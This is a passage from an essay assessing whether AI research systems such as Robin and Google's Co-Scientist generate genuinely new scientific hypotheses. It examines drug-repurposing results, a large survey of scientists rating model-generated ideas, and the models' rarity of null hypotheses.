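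Robin searched the literature and proposed that boosting phagocytosis in this layer with a drug might treat the disease. It then suggested candidate drugs, analysed the measurements that came back and suggested more. The best of these was ripasudil, which blocks enzymes called Rho kinases and which doctors in Japan already prescribe for glaucoma. Robin also proposed a follow-up experiment on gene activity, and its analysis pointed to a gene for a pump that removes fats from cells.

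People chose the disease, grew the cells, added the drugs and measured how much the cells swallowed. Ghareeb and Chang accurately call the approach "semi-autonomous", but in the same abstract they say that Robin discovered and validated the drug "autonomously". They also describe ripasudil as a "novel treatment", but the experiments showed only that it makes cells in a dish swallow more. For ripasudil to be a treatment, enough of it would have to reach the back of a patient's eye and have the same effect there, and that effect would have to slow the loss of sight. The disease has several contributing causes, so the last step could fail even if the others succeed.

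Ghareeb and Chang say that nobody had previously proposed ripasudil for this disease. If so, Robin's proposal was still new only in a narrow sense, because it joined a known weakness of the diseased eye to a known type of drug. Cell biologists already used another Rho kinase inhibitor to help grow retinal pigment epithelium in the laboratory, so they knew that drugs of this class affect these cells.

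Robin received something like the experience that Zahavy thinks language models lack, because it could change its next suggestion when an experiment gave a disappointing result. A laboratory is better for this than a simulator, which can have the wrong laws of nature built into it. But Zahavy can't credit the laboratory for Robin's main explanatory idea, that boosting phagocytosis might help, because it came from the literature before any of the experiments.

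### Other drugs and other laboratories

*Nature* published papers on Co-Scientist and the FutureHouse system on the same day in May 2026. Ars Technica's *Two AI-based science assistants succeed with drug-retargeting tasks* (2026) observed that both presented only biological data and "largely straightforward hypotheses" that a certain drug will work for a certain disease.

Google's leukaemia test shows how much of the answer such a request can specify in advance. The researchers asked Co-Scientist for an existing drug that would stop the growth of acute myeloid leukaemia cells, named a cell line on which it should work, and asked for concentrations to test. The suggestions included some drugs that already had preclinical evidence behind them and others, such as KIRA6 and leflunomide, that were new to this disease. Laboratory tests on cells supported some of the candidates. *The Calibration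 Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026), which examines what researchers can justifiably claim from such evidence, would limit the conclusion to the claim that the system, guided by experts, generated candidates that then received support in cell experiments.

In one comparison with a human expert, Gary Peltz of Stanford University and Co-Scientist each chose existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, the scarring that leads to cirrhosis. According to Google DeepMind, Peltz picked two candidates after reviewing the literature, and Co-Scientist picked three. In tests on live human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs worked, while two of Co-Scientist's blocked the scarring and helped the cells regenerate. One of those two was vorinostat, an approved cancer drug.

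Five drugs are too few to make this a clear win for Co-Scientist. If exactly two of the five were going to work, and who had picked them made no difference, the chance that both would be among Co-Scientist's three is 3 in 10. The test was also more one of judgement than of invention, because both Peltz and the system were choosing from existing drugs, and earlier laboratory studies had already found that drugs of vorinostat's type could reduce scarring.

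Clare Bryant's work at the University of Cambridge comes closer to seeking an explanation. She studies why some infections become severe when they pass from animals to people. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that she gave Co-Scientist a summary of a grant proposal on flu in birds and humans, and it returned a ranked set of hypotheses. She hadn't considered some of them, and found those the most thought-provoking. An expert's interest in a hypothesis is a reason to test it, but can't replace the experiment. The largest study of AI hypotheses so far has the same limitation.

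### What 6,749 scientists thought of the ideas

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, asked scientists to judge ideas that AI generated from their papers. They collected 121,640 recent preprints, mostly in biology and medicine, with smaller shares from social science and chemistry. A language model extracted the puzzle each paper addressed, the relevant background, and the authors' hypotheses. A program then removed any puzzle or background that contained a sentence too similar to those hypotheses. The researchers gave the remaining puzzles and backgrounds to 26 language models and asked them for hypotheses.

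Each author received five of the results, chosen to be as different from one another as possible. They rated how novel each result was, how feasible it would be to test, how likely it was to be true, and how willing they would be to adopt it in their own work. 6,749 scientists returned 25,139 sets of ratings. The researchers checked that participants understood the scales and removed careless answers. Those who replied were similar to those who didn't in age, publications, citations and earlier use of AI.

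The nineteen models that answered without an extended stage of reasoning tended to give similar hypotheses for a given paper, which Bao and colleagues call a "hivemind". The five reasoning models gave a wider range, which counts against the view that language models can only produce the most typical idea.

The scientists' own preferences were conservative. On a nine-point scale, each extra point for probability went with a rise of 0.31 in their willingness to adopt an idea, compared with 0.12 for each extra point for novelty. They also preferred ideas that resembled their own. On a similarity scale where 1 means that two texts are equivalent, each increase of 0.1 went with a rating about 0.34 points higher for probability and 0.32 points lower for novelty. Even among ideas with the same ratings, the scientists were more willing to adopt the one that more closely resembled their own.

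Such ratings therefore can't replace experiments. A probability rating records what an expert expects, and experts would learn the most from hypotheses they don't expect to be true. Penadés and Costa might have given the correct hypothesis a low probability when they still thought that cf-PICIs take tails only from phages in the same cell. Peltz presumably thought the two drugs he chose himself were more promising than most others, but both failed. The scientists also rated only AI ideas, so their ratings don't show whether a colleague's suggestions would have scored higher.

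The ratings are still useful for checking the automatic judges that many AI research systems rely on. Three language models rated the same hypotheses, and the correlation between their scores and the scientists' did not exceed 0.35 on any measure. A correlation of 0.35 means that one set of scores accounts for about 12 per cent of the variation in the other. The models gave nearly every hypothesis a moderately good score. Co-Scientist's tournament also depends on a language model's preferences, although it compares ideas directly. When Bao and colleagues had models compare hypotheses this way, the models agreed with the scientists on 53 to 61 per cent of pairs.

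They then trained a small model on the scientists' ratings. In biology, its choice of the more novel of two ideas matched theirs 69 per cent of the time. For comparison, two reviewers of the same conference papers agreed about 61 per cent of the time on which paper was better. A model can therefore learn what specialists currently like, which would help it produce ideas they want to test but would also teach it their prejudices.

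### Hypotheses that nothing happens

Bao and colleagues draw their boldest conclusion from null hypotheses, which state that there is no effect, relationship or difference, for example that a certain gene has no influence on a certain disease. They trained a classifier to recognise null hypotheses and applied it to hypotheses from people and machines. According to the abstract, no model spontaneously proposes null hypotheses, but the results are less absolute. People rarely proposed them, and every model did so even less often, including two research agents, one of which could search the web. The study's later title, in which AI "rarely" says no, is more accurate.

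This matters for Zahavy's example because the equivalence principle is also a claim that there is no difference. A system that always looks for an effect would be unlikely to think of it. However, the principle also explained something, whereas most null hypotheses in biology only rule out one possible cause, so proposing a null hypothesis is not the same skill as proposing the equivalence principle.

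Bao and colleagues blame the training data. Scientists publish positive findings and leave failed experiments unpublished, so the data contains far more about what is connected than about what isn't. They add that much negative knowledge exists only in notebooks, rejected grant proposals and conversation, which is similar to Collins's point about physicists. If this is the cause, recording failures and training models on them would fix the problem without adding a world model.

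The comparison may also be unfair to the models. The human hypotheses came from finished papers, and some authors had probably reworded theirs after seeing the results. An author who found no effect, for example, had good reason to hypothesize that there was none. The models saw only the puzzle and the background, and a puzzle usually prompts an explanation rather than a hypothesis of no effect. One could remove the human authors' advantage by using plans that scientists registered before they began their experiments.

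Another useful test would be to ask the models directly for a null hypothesis and have scientists rate it. Any current model can write "A has no effect on B", and models in Shi and colleagues' puzzles could abandon a natural answer when told to. Finding an absence of effect that would surprise people is harder. Bao and colleagues call the shortage of null hypotheses "a structural feature of how LLMs learn", but they measured whether models propose them without being asked, and such a habit is much easier to change than an inability.

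The models in the study are also old by now. The strongest were OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and a version of DeepSeek-R1, all from the first half of 2025. Since the reasoning models produced more varied ideas than the others, later models may not share the same weaknesses.

Bao and colleagues also searched nearly 39 million papers in medicine and social science for effects on science as a whole. The share of abstracts without any null claim had been falling, but it rose after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. They attribute the rise to language models, and the timing fits, but they can't tell which researchers used a chatbot to form a hypothesis and which used one only to write a more confident abstract.

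### Between a list and a new word

In most of the drug proposals, the system had to judge which existing drugs would help. Zahavy, by The Decoder's account, concedes that language models can make this kind of choice from a list of known options. Co-Scientist's explanation for the spread of cf-PICIs wasn't on any list of known explanations, so the system had to put it together. But capsids, tails and islands all had names already, so the system didn't have to invent a cause that nobody has words for, which is what Zahavy thinks language models can't do. Most of the hypotheses that biologists propose are also new combinations of things that already have names.

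Even a more revolutionary hypothesis in biology may not need new words. Scrapie, a fatal disease of sheep, puzzled researchers in the 1960s because it remained infectious after radiation that should have destroyed any virus's genetic material. In 1967 the mathematician John Griffith suggested ways in which a protein alone might cause it, using words that every biologist knew. Stanley Prusiner coined the word "prion" 15 years later. Griffith's idea was revolutionary because it contradicted the belief that nothing can reproduce itself in a host without DNA or RNA.

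As with the Erdős disproof, the test is how much the idea changes accepted belief, and the ripasudil proposal overturns none. The explanation for cf-PICIs conflicted with one laboratory's belief about where an island gets its tail, but left the rest of biology unchanged. It is a real counterexample to Zahavy's broad claim, though it changed far less than the prion hypothesis did.

How people have built and used these systems could explain some of that distance. Users asked for a drug for a named disease or an explanation of a particular fact, and none of these requests required challenging a basic belief. Co-Scientist also reviews its own ideas for plausibility, using an agent that Google DeepMind (2026) describes as a virtual peer reviewer, which checks hypotheses for correctness, quality and novelty. In 1967 such a reviewer would have had good grounds to reject the idea of an infectious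 protein. Google DeepMind acknowledges in *Conjecture Machines* that tuning an agent for caution keeps its ideas closer to what is already known, while tuning it for originality leads to more mistakes.

Researchers could take the hypotheses that Co-Scientist's reviewing agent marked down for conflicting with accepted biology, have specialists remove those that existing data already refute, and test a random sample of the rest. Most would be wrong, and each test would take laboratory time that could go to a safer idea. Google DeepMind already sees testing as the bottleneck, since its agents can produce hypotheses far faster than laboratories can check them. With limited capacity for testing, scientists who value probability well above novelty will tend to test the ideas that look most likely, and a machine-generated hypothesis comparable to the infectious protein could go untested.
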